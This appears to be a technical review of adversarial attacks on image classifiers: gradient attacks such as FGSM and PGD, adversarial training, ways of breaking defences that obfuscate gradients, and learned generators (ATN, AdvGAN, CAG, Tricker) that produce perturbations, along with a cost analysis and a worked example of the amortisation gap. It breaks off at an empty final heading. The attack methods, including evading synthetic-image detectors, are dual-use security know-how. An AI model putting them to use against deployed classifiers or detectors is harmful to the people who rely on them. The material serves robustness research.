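# Learned generators of adversarial examples, and whether they can keep up with a classifier in training

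## Worst-case robustness and how attacks estimate it

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, altered within set limits so that the model gives a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph whose pixels are changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but an image classifier that labeled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Attackers commonly look for such an alteration by running a separate gradient search on each image. Dong, Deng and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that a neural network can generate the alterations instead. Both kinds of attack are judged against the damage that the worst permitted alteration would do.

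### The allowed changes and the worst-case loss

Let x be an image and y its correct label, and let the defender be a classifier f_θ with weights θ. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, most often by capping the change to each pixel value so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, also written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. On the 0 to 255 scale of colour intensities, each value may change by at most eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

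The strength of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the classifier or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured the difference on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% when the same attack was computed on the classifier itself. Because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, a claim of robustness has to hold in the white-box setting.

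The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The worst-case loss is then

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The maximum is taken inside the average, so each image gets its own most damaging perturbation. Papers usually report a more concrete measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack.

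### One gradient step, and many

If the loss were a linear function of the image, finding the maximum would be easy. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To first order, adding δ changes the loss by g·δ, and under a per-pixel cap the best choice is to push every pixel by the full ε in the direction in which its own gradient entry points. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

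$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y))$$

The same calculation explains why tiny changes do so much harm. If the gradient has n entries of average size m, the loss rises by about εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, but for a deep network it relies on a linear approximation. That approximation is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

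Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps, and looks at the gradient again after each:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ⁰ at random from the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δᵗ.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back onto the allowed set. Under a per-pixel cap this means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
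5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are done.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^t), y))\right)$$

Because the starting point is random, the attacker can rerun the procedure from a different point and keep the most damaging result. FGSM needs one gradient per image, K-step PGD needs K, and K-step PGD with S starts needs K × S. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

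Extra passes considerably lower a classifier's measured accuracy, even though its weights stay the same. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their defended network's accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which takes 2,000 gradients per image.

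### Why the maximum stays out of reach

The loss of a deep network is a non-concave function of δ with many separate peaks, and climbing one peak gives no information about the height of the others. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, note that solving the maximisation exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The allowed set around one CIFAR-10 image is a cube with 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check, and the highest loss may not be at a corner.

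Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found the problem easier than it looks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The peaks in the loss that it reached were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their heights were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, and their experiment could hardly rule these out because every run used the same kind of search.

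### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training tries to find the weights with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta R(\theta) = \min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the images using the classifier's current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The justification for this is Danskin's theorem. If δ* is the exact maximiser for an image, then the gradient of the loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because common networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate δ*. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

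Adversarial training works only if the attack targets the model's weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher.

Training against a weak attack can leave a classifier vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but showed no robustness to PGD. Huang and colleagues describe a sudden form of this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly while accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero. Their plots of the loss around the training images showed that the highest loss had moved to the middle of the allowed range, where a single large step passes over it. More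 careful one-step methods delay the failure. In CIFAR-100 results from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM, a one-step method with added noise, came close to ten-step PGD training at ε = 8/255, with 22.68% robust accuracy against 23.78%. At 32/255, N-FGSM scored 0.00% and PGD training scored 4.13%.

The trainer wants to lower R(θ) but can only lower the loss that the attack finds. That loss can fall because the classifier has become more robust or because the attack has become weaker, and the loss alone doesn't show which has happened.

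### Bounds from below and from above

An attack returns one of the allowed perturbations, so the resulting loss cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The average loss under attack across images is therefore a lower bound on R(θ). Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that estimate.

An upper bound on the worst-case loss requires a proof. Formal verification computes limits on the classifier's outputs that hold for every δ in the allowed set. If those limits guarantee that the correct label ranks first, no attack within that set can succeed on that image. This proof, called a certificate, also gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

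RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, has one CIFAR-10 entry with both an attack-based estimate and a proven lower bound on accuracy at ε = 8/255. Attacks leave it with 32.64% accuracy, and its certificate proves 32.24%, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The tradeoff is low accuracy on unaltered images, of which this small network labels only 44.73% correctly. The top entries score far higher under attack but have no proven bound, so their scores measure only their resistance to known attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point to the underlying asymmetry that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

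### Gradients that mislead the attack

An attack that follows gradients does badly when the gradients are uninformative, even if the classifier is fragile. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can cause this. It may contain an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness so that one gradient sample is a poor estimate of the average, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven appeared robust because of such effects. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven, taken on their own, fell to 0% accuracy. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, did not rely on these effects and kept 47% accuracy.

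One of the repairs shows how little protection a missing derivative can give. Suppose a defence first passes the image through a noise-removing filter that has no derivative. Because the filter's output closely resembles its input, the attacker can run the filter as usual on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for gradient ascent. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

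Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defense may be obfuscating its gradients: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses. Allowing larger perturbations should also make an attack succeed more often, and removing the limit should bring its success rate to 100%. Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that gradients were not obfuscated. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so a defense can show none of them and still obfuscate its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had given much the same caveat.

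### AutoAttack and the current record

In practice, researchers estimate worst-case robustness by running several different kinds of attack. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four. Two are versions of PGD, both named APGD, that need no hand-tuned settings and maximise different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, so misleading gradients do not hinder it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Two attacks with the same overall success rate may succeed on different images, and this rule counts all of those images as failures. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers cannot test their own defence with a poorly tuned attack.

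For ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, the AutoAttack ensemble changes the robustness estimate little. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy under 40-step PGD about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that, on its models, the rest of the suite found no adversarial examples that the two APGD attacks had missed, and interprets this as consistent with the gradients not being masked.

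AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* acknowledges that attacks designed for a particular defence are valuable, but argues that they take too much time and are hard to standardise. RobustBench instead restricts which models may enter and welcomes outside evaluations. Its leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. One entry, which uses an unusual activation function, has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% in that column.

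The correction changes which model ranks first. As of 2 April 2026, a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues led the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. MeanSparse adds an operation to that network after training and raises its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. When BPDA is used to repair the gradients, the score is 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks models by the AutoAttack column and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust. He counts 98 defended models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. A standard network with no defence scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, and the entry for Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% under attack.

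The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from training runs at many scales that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation. In a small study, they showed people the perturbed images that fool their best model and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack also levels off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer look like their original class. The definition of R(θ) assumes that y stays correct everywhere in the allowed set, which is not always true at 8/255.

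Reaching 73.71% took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the customary ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. At ten gradients per image, the attack alone requires three billion gradient computations for one pass over their images, and it starts its search afresh on every image.

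## Generators trained against a fixed classifier

An amortised attack does the expensive part of the search once, in advance. The attacker trains a network g_φ, the generator, to output a perturbation for any image it receives, so that one set of weights φ replaces a separate δ for every image. The classifier's weights θ stay frozen, and the attacker looks for the generator with the highest average loss:

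$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x+g_\phi(x)), y)\right] \quad \text{with } \|g_\phi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every } x$$

In the definition of R(θ) the maximum stood inside the average. Here it stands outside, because all images share φ.

A training step begins like a step of PGD. The attacker adds g_φ(x) to each image in a batch, runs the result through the classifier and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. PGD would use that gradient to adjust this one image. In an amortised attack, backpropagation carries it on into the generator:

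$$\nabla_\phi L = \left(\frac{\partial g_\phi(x)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+g_\phi(x)), y)$$

The attacker then updates φ, which also changes the perturbations for all other images. After training, perturbing a new image takes one forward pass through the generator and requires no access to the classifier.

The generator also has to stay within the budget. One way is to pass its raw output h_φ(x) through the tanh function, which lies strictly between −1 and 1, and multiply by ε:

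$$g_\phi(x) = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(h_\phi(x))$$

Scaling a tanh output by ε ensures that no pixel changes by more than ε, whatever the generator's weights. But tanh flattens out near its limits. At 99% of the cap its slope is about 0.02, so a pixel that has nearly reached the cap hardly responds to further training. Some generators instead output a perturbation of any size, which the attacker projects into the budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, describes one such method, CDTP. Other attackers only add a term to the training loss that penalises large perturbations, which sets no firm limit for any single image.

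### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators (ATNs) to push a classifier towards a target class t of the attacker's choice. A perturbing ATN computes a change G(x) and outputs tanh(x + G(x)). The tanh here keeps the finished image within the valid range of pixel values, but it does not cap the change. An autoencoding ATN reconstructs the whole image and works the adversarial signal into the reconstruction. With x′ for the output image, both forms minimise

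$$\beta \, L_X(x', x) + L_Y\big(f_\theta(x'),\, r_\alpha(f_\theta(x), t)\big)$$

where L_X measures how far the image has moved and L_Y how far the classifier's output is from the one the attacker wants.

The reranking function r_α constructs that desired output. It takes the classifier's probabilities for the unaltered image, sets the target class's probability to α times the largest one, and rescales them all to sum to one. With α = 1.5 and 7 as the target, probabilities of 0.6 for a 3, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 7 become 0.5 for the 7, 0.33 for the 3 and 0.17 for the 8. The 7 now ranks first, and the other digits keep their order. Baluja and Fischer preserved that order to keep the changes to the image small. Training needs no labels, because the desired output is computed from the classifier's own probabilities.

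Baluja and Fischer trained ten adversarial transformation networks (ATNs) on MNIST, one per target digit, against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. They lowered β, the weight of the penalty for changing the image, from 0.010 to 0.001. With their simplest architecture, this raised the share of test images that the classifier assigned to the target digit from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less and less like the originals. These rates are not comparable with those of attacks that limit the change to a fixed ε, because the penalty discourages large changes without setting a limit.

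On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, autoencoding ATNs made the classifier assign between 56.6% and 92.1% of test images to the chosen class. Perturbing ATNs reached 85.6% when the target was a zebra, but at most 0.2% when it was a volcano, even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on the volcano class. None of the classifiers in these experiments had a defence.

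### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network to judge realism. Their method, AdvGAN, borrows from the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. The AdvGAN generator outputs a perturbation and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|g_\phi(x)\|_2 - c)$$

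The attack loss L_adv falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards the target class. The realism loss L_GAN rises when the discriminator can separate perturbed images from unaltered ones. The last term is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean length exceeds c, then increases with the length.

The discriminator improved the attack's success rate as well as the appearance of the images. On MNIST, with every pixel change capped at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length, which is close to Baluja and Fischer's objective. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvGAN succeeded on 99.3% of images at a cap of 8/255.

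Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-white-box, because the attacker needs the classifier's gradients to train the generator but not to use it. For the black-box setting, they first trained a copy to imitate the classifier's outputs (distillation) and attacked the copy. A copy trained once on ordinary images did not predict well how the original would classify perturbed ones, and the attack fooled one CIFAR-10 network on only 10.3% of images. They then alternated between updating the generator against the current copy and training the copy on the original classifier's outputs for the generator's latest images. Success on the same network rose to 78.5%.

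AdvGAN succeeds much less often against defended classifiers. Xiao and colleagues tested three defences: adversarial training with FGSM, FGSM training with additional examples made on other networks, and the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The attacker did not know about the defence and made its examples on the undefended version of the classifier, so the test measures transfer more than the strength of an attack aimed at the defended weights. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, AdvGAN succeeded on 29.47% of images, compared with 22.8% for FGSM. On PGD-trained MNIST networks, its success rate was between 5.6% and 12.6%, and FGSM did better on one of them.

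AdvGAN came first in the black-box part of a public MNIST challenge by lowering the defended network's accuracy to 92.76%, which means it fooled the network on about 7% of digits. The 92.76% figure is widely quoted and easy to misread as the attack's success rate. In the white-box part, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93%, against 93.66% for the PGD attack in the same comparison. Most of that advantage disappears against the restarted PGD search of Mądry and colleagues, which lowered their MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3%.

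### One generator for every target class

An attacker who wants to choose the target class needs a separate ATN or AdvGAN generator for each class, which means a thousand networks for ImageNet. *CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a single generator instead. Its inputs are the image, two learned layers of numbers (one for the true class and one for the target), and a class activation map, which marks the regions that most influence the classifier's decision. Training pairs each image with a random target, so the same weights have to work for all classes. The whole attack on ImageNet takes up 222 MB, while a thousand separate generators, each the size of this one, would need about 30 GB.

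On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, CAG hit the randomly chosen target class 97.29% of the time and PGD 99.56%, with perturbations of similar length. CAG took 1.44 seconds and PGD took 12 minutes 56 seconds. Phan and colleagues tested only defences that alter the image before classification, such as JPEG compression and pixel deflection, which replaces pixels with their neighbours. They did not test adversarial training. CAG usually lowered accuracy more than iterated FGSM did under these defences, but with pixel deflection the classifiers kept 27.63% accuracy against CAG and 14.76% against iterated FGSM.

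### Whole images, and one pattern for all

ATNs, AdvGAN and CAG all start from an existing image. A generator can also produce an adversarial image from random noise and a class label, so there is no original to stay close to and no ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier gets the image wrong and a person would still assign it the intended class.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated new adversarial images but searched for each one separately. They trained an ordinary GAN without reference to the classifier, then ran gradient descent on its input noise until the classifier erred while a separate classifier still recognised the intended class. An image counted as a success if most of its five human labellers also chose the intended class. Against an MNIST classifier with a certificate at ε = 0.1, 88.8% of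 the images succeeded. The certificate guarantees that perturbations within that budget can succeed on at most 5.8% of digits. It remains valid because it covers only small changes to given images, and these images are new.

*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and Hopcroft, 2019) removes the search. Wang and colleagues copied a trained GAN and kept training the copy to generate images that the target classifier would misclassify, penalizing differences from the original GAN's output for the same noise. The copy then generates an adversarial image in a single forward pass. Against four PGD-trained MNIST classifiers, it succeeded on 90.0% to 99.7% of images, while PGD with perturbations capped at 0.3 succeeded on 5.9% to 81.1%. AT-GAN has no such cap, so these rates don't show that it is a stronger attack under one. Wang and colleagues also counted any disagreement between the classifier and the requested label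 as a success and, unlike Song and colleagues, did not have people check the labels. *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (Yu, Song and Lu, 2019) combines the two approaches in a network that generates both an image and a perturbation to add to it.

At the opposite extreme is the universal perturbation, a single pattern v that the attacker adds to every image. It amounts to a generator that ignores its input. Any generator able to output a constant can do at least as well as the best universal pattern, and none can beat a separate optimum for each image:

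$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x+v), y)\right] \;\le\; \max_\phi \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x+g_\phi(x)), y)\right] \;\le\; R(\theta)$$

In practice, training can produce a generator that adds nearly the same pattern to every image. Baluja and Fischer's perturbing ATNs mostly did this on ImageNet, and one of them overlaid a faint soccer ball on everything. *NAT* (2025), which trains generators to disrupt single neurons of a network, reports that generative attacks still often produce one pattern regardless of the input. A high success rate on an undefended classifier therefore does not prove that a generator has learned to adapt its perturbation to each image.

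*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) trains a GAN and a robust classifier together, but its attack is not amortised despite the generator, because it runs PGD afresh on each real image. The GAN supplies extra training images, which raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under strong attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. This improvement is not evidence about learned attackers.

### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Most of these attacks still run a separate search for each image. *AdvAD* (2025) uses the mathematics of diffusion but trains no additional network, and computes its guidance from the attacked model during each run. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the target model's gradients to adjust the noise used to generate each image, and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) takes 30 steps of gradient descent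 on the starting noise. The computation these attacks need is closer to that of PGD or the search of Song and colleagues than to that of AdvGAN.

A few methods amortise the search for adversarial examples. *Dual-Flow* (2025) trains a flow-based model, a close relative of diffusion models, to attack any image without new gradients from the target. It describes all earlier diffusion attacks as relying on iterative optimisation. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beerens and colleagues poisoned a diffusion model's training set so that the model produces adversarial images without any guidance. Other methods train on pairs of clean and adversarial images, an approach that *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) says may be impractical. These methods need the adversarial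 images before training starts, so the search moves to data preparation.

Plain feed-forward generators are also still used. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Tricker to alter computer-generated images so that detectors classify them as real. Each Tricker has about 8 million weights and is trained on 4,000 images against one detector. Across 20 pairings of detector and image source, the detectors flagged an average of 0.71% of the altered images as fake. They flagged 1.56% under MIG and 0.35% under MuMoDIG, two per-image attacks that capped the change at 16/255. Tricker has no cap, only a penalty on the average change. The detectors had not been adversarially trained.

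### When a generator pays for itself

Published running times usually leave out the time spent training the generator. Xiao and colleagues report less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 AdvGAN examples, against 0.06 seconds for FGSM, and Yu and colleagues report 13 milliseconds per image against 53. Whether the attacker saves time overall depends on how many images the generator attacks once trained.

Count one forward and one backward pass through the classifier as a single pass. Training a generator on N images for E epochs, or runs through the training set, takes N × E passes. K-step PGD on M images takes K × M. The costs are equal when

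$$M = \frac{N \times E}{K}$$

Training a generator on 50,000 images for 60 epochs takes 3 million passes through the classifier, as many as running 20-step PGD on 150,000 images. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so PGD could attack all of it with a fifteenth as many passes. This count leaves out the generator's own computation. If running the generator takes as much computation as running the classifier, the total for training roughly doubles, and the break-even point rises from 150,000 images to about 300,000.

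The same calculation for three published generators gives very different answers:

| Generator | Training | Classifier passes | Images at which 20-step PGD costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATN on ImageNet, one target class | 6,400 batches of 20 images | 128,000 | 6,400 |
| Tricker, one detector | 4,000 images, up to 60 epochs | up to 240,000 | up to 12,000 |
| CAG on CIFAR-10, all target classes | 50,000 images, 500 epochs | 25 million | 1.25 million |

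The CAG row assumes the standard CIFAR-10 training set. Phan and colleagues let PGD run for up to 50 steps, which would lower their break-even point to 500,000 images. That is still fifty times the number they attacked. Tricker can take far less compute to train than its row implies. In one configuration it fooled its detector on nearly 99% of validation images by the third epoch, after 12,000 passes, and the remaining epochs mainly improved image quality.

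The depth of the search that the generator replaces matters just as much. If it replaced one-step FGSM, the generator in the worked example would have to attack 3 million images to break even on compute, and would do so only if running it took much less compute than running the classifier. If it replaced a search with 2,000 gradients per image, it would need only 1,500 images, but it would also have to find perturbations as damaging as those of a very thorough search.

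### After the classifier changes

All of this assumes that θ stays fixed. Baluja and Fischer tested one MNIST generator on classifiers it had not trained against. It succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own target, but on 15.7% against a network with the same architecture and different starting weights. CAG transferred better, averaging 83.78% on five other CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 89.24% when random parts of the perturbation were missing during training. But those classifiers had never trained on adversarial examples. A classifier in adversarial training changes to resist the examples it receives, so AdvGAN's low success on defended networks is the closer comparison.

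Retraining the generator from scratch at every epoch would take more computation than PGD. One epoch of adversarial training with 20-step PGD on 50,000 images takes a million passes for the attack, while training the generator of the worked example takes three million. The generator would also still go out of date between retrainings. Amortisation can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training only if the old weights φ remain a good enough starting point for a few updates to restore the generator. With one generator update per classifier update, the attack needs one pass per image, compared with twenty for PGD.

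Baluja and Fischer suggested training a set of ATNs on a saved checkpoint of a classifier, mixing their output into the classifier's training batches, and replacing any ATN that stopped producing successful examples. They did not test this scheme. Training an ATN took hours, compared with weeks for the ImageNet classifier. AdvGAN's black-box procedure carried a generator's weights over from one version of a classifier to the next, but that classifier was a copy trained to imitate the black box, not to resist the generator's attacks.

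*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly defeats the attack of Song and colleagues, whose GAN stays fixed while the classifier learns to label the images the GAN can generate. It also found that the same defence failed against a GAN that the attacker trained on the target classifier.

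## The gap between a generator and per-sample search

That no generator's average loss can exceed R(θ) takes two lines to prove. Write L(θ, φ) for the average loss that the generator g_φ causes on the classifier f_θ. For every image x with label y, the output g_φ(x) is one of the allowed perturbations, so

$$L(f_\theta(x+g_\phi(x)), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

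Averaging both sides over all images gives L(θ, φ) ≤ R(θ) for every φ, including the best one. The best generator reaches R(θ) only if it outputs a most damaging perturbation for every image, except on a set of images with probability zero. To do this, it needs enough capacity and enough information. The most damaging perturbation depends on the label, which a generator that is given only the image has to infer. Random outputs do not raise this limit because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the expected loss over a distribution of δ is no higher than the loss at the single worst δ.

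### Amortisation gap and tracking error

The total shortfall at weights θ splits into two parts:

$$R(\theta) - L(\theta,\phi) = \underbrace{R(\theta) - \max_{\phi'} L(\theta,\phi')}_{\text{amortisation gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{\phi'} L(\theta,\phi') - L(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{tracking error}}$$

The amortisation gap is how far even the best generator of a given design falls short of the best perturbation for each image. Longer training does not reduce it, though a different network might. The tracking error is the further shortfall that occurs when the generator's current weights φ are not the best ones for the classifier's current weights θ. More training can reduce this error if the classifier is frozen. But if the classifier is also in training, every update to θ can change the best φ, so the error can grow while φ stays the same.

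Neither part can be negative. Both are averages over a set of images, and a generator may do worse on images it did not train on. With both parts measured on the training images, the shortfall on new images has a third term:

$$\text{generalisation error} = \big[R(\theta) - L(\theta,\phi)\big]_{\text{new}} - \big[R(\theta) - L(\theta,\phi)\big]_{\text{training}}$$

Per-sample search has no such term, because it solves each image afresh.

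Only L(θ, φ) is easy to measure. Nobody can compute R(θ) exactly for a large network, and training a generator is not guaranteed to find the best φ. Experiments therefore compare a trained generator with a strong search, and the difference between them depends on all three terms and on how far the search itself falls short of R(θ).

### A worked example

Let the input be a single number x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Let the loss be |x + δ|, where the perturbation δ has a budget of 0.1. Without a perturbation, the average loss is 0.5. The best attack pushes every input away from zero, with δ = 0.1 for positive x and δ = −0.1 for negative x. This adds 0.1 to every loss, so the average worst-case loss is 0.6.

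A constant perturbation c gives an average loss of (1 + c²)/2. The best constant, 0.1 in either direction, therefore raises the average loss by only 0.005. Adding 0.1 to every input raises the loss on positive inputs but lowers it on almost all negative ones.

A generator that outputs x itself, clipped to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, does much better. On the nine tenths of inputs that lie at least 0.1 from zero, it gains the full 0.1. On the rest it doubles the input and gains |x|, which averages 0.05. The average gain is

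$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

The entire 0.005 shortfall comes from inputs near zero, where the best perturbation jumps from −0.1 to 0.1. A continuous function cannot make that jump, but a steeper one comes closer to it. If the generator outputs kx, clipped in the same way, with k of at least 0.1, the shortfall is 0.005/k. A slope of 10 reduces it to 0.0005, but no finite slope removes it.

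The slope also separates the two parts of the shortfall. Suppose the design allows slopes up to 1 and training has reached 0.5 so far. The total shortfall is 0.01. Half of it is the amortisation gap, which would remain even at a slope of 1, and the other half is tracking error.

### What more capacity buys

The term "amortisation gap" comes from research on variational autoencoders, models that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. An encoder network predicts a probability distribution over codes for each image. Optimising that distribution separately for each image would be more accurate but far slower. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) called the accuracy lost by using the encoder's prediction the amortisation gap. They measured it with the encoder as training had left it, so their figure includes what this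 report calls tracking error.

Cremer and colleagues ran the separate optimisation until it stopped improving, which was so slow that they used only 1,000 MNIST images and 100 from a simplified CIFAR-10. The encoder accounted for 1.34 of the total shortfall of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) on MNIST, and 37.47 of 52.22 nats on the simplified CIFAR-10. The rest came from using distributions too simple to match the true one, a limit that doesn't apply when the output is a single perturbation.

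Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST, and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Cremer and colleagues also froze a trained MNIST decoder, the half of the model that rebuilds the image, and fitted a new encoder with no hidden layers, which gave a gap of 43.22 nats.

These gains were on training images. On held-out images the larger encoder overfitted, and its predictions were significantly worse than those of a model given a more flexible output distribution instead. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the encoder's capacity can therefore improve results on new data. A larger attack generator may likewise reduce the amortisation gap but increase the generalisation error, so it has to be compared with search on images it has not seen.

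The sizes of these gaps do not carry over to attacks, because a generator and a classifier in adversarial training have opposite objectives. An encoder and its decoder share a training objective, and Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder adapts to suit the encoder's simple distributions.

In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) treats encoders as one case of a general method that also covers robots' learned control policies. He distinguishes fully amortised models, which map an input straight to a solution, from semi-amortised ones, which also use the objective while solving. Fully amortised models tend to work best when the solution changes predictably with the input, has at most some thousands of dimensions, and comes from a fairly narrow range of problems. A CIFAR-10 perturbation, with 3,072 dimensions, is small enough, but it is less clear that it changes predictably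 with the image. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of similar height, so a small change to the image could move the highest point from one peak to another, much as it jumps at zero in the worked example.

Amos warns that training a model to reproduce known solutions can fail if they are not unique. In the worked example, perturbations of 0.1 and −0.1 are equally damaging at x = 0, and a generator trained to minimise its squared distance from both would output their average, which is zero. Training on the classifier's loss avoids this because the generator can output either perturbation and score equally well.

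### Measurements on CIFAR-10

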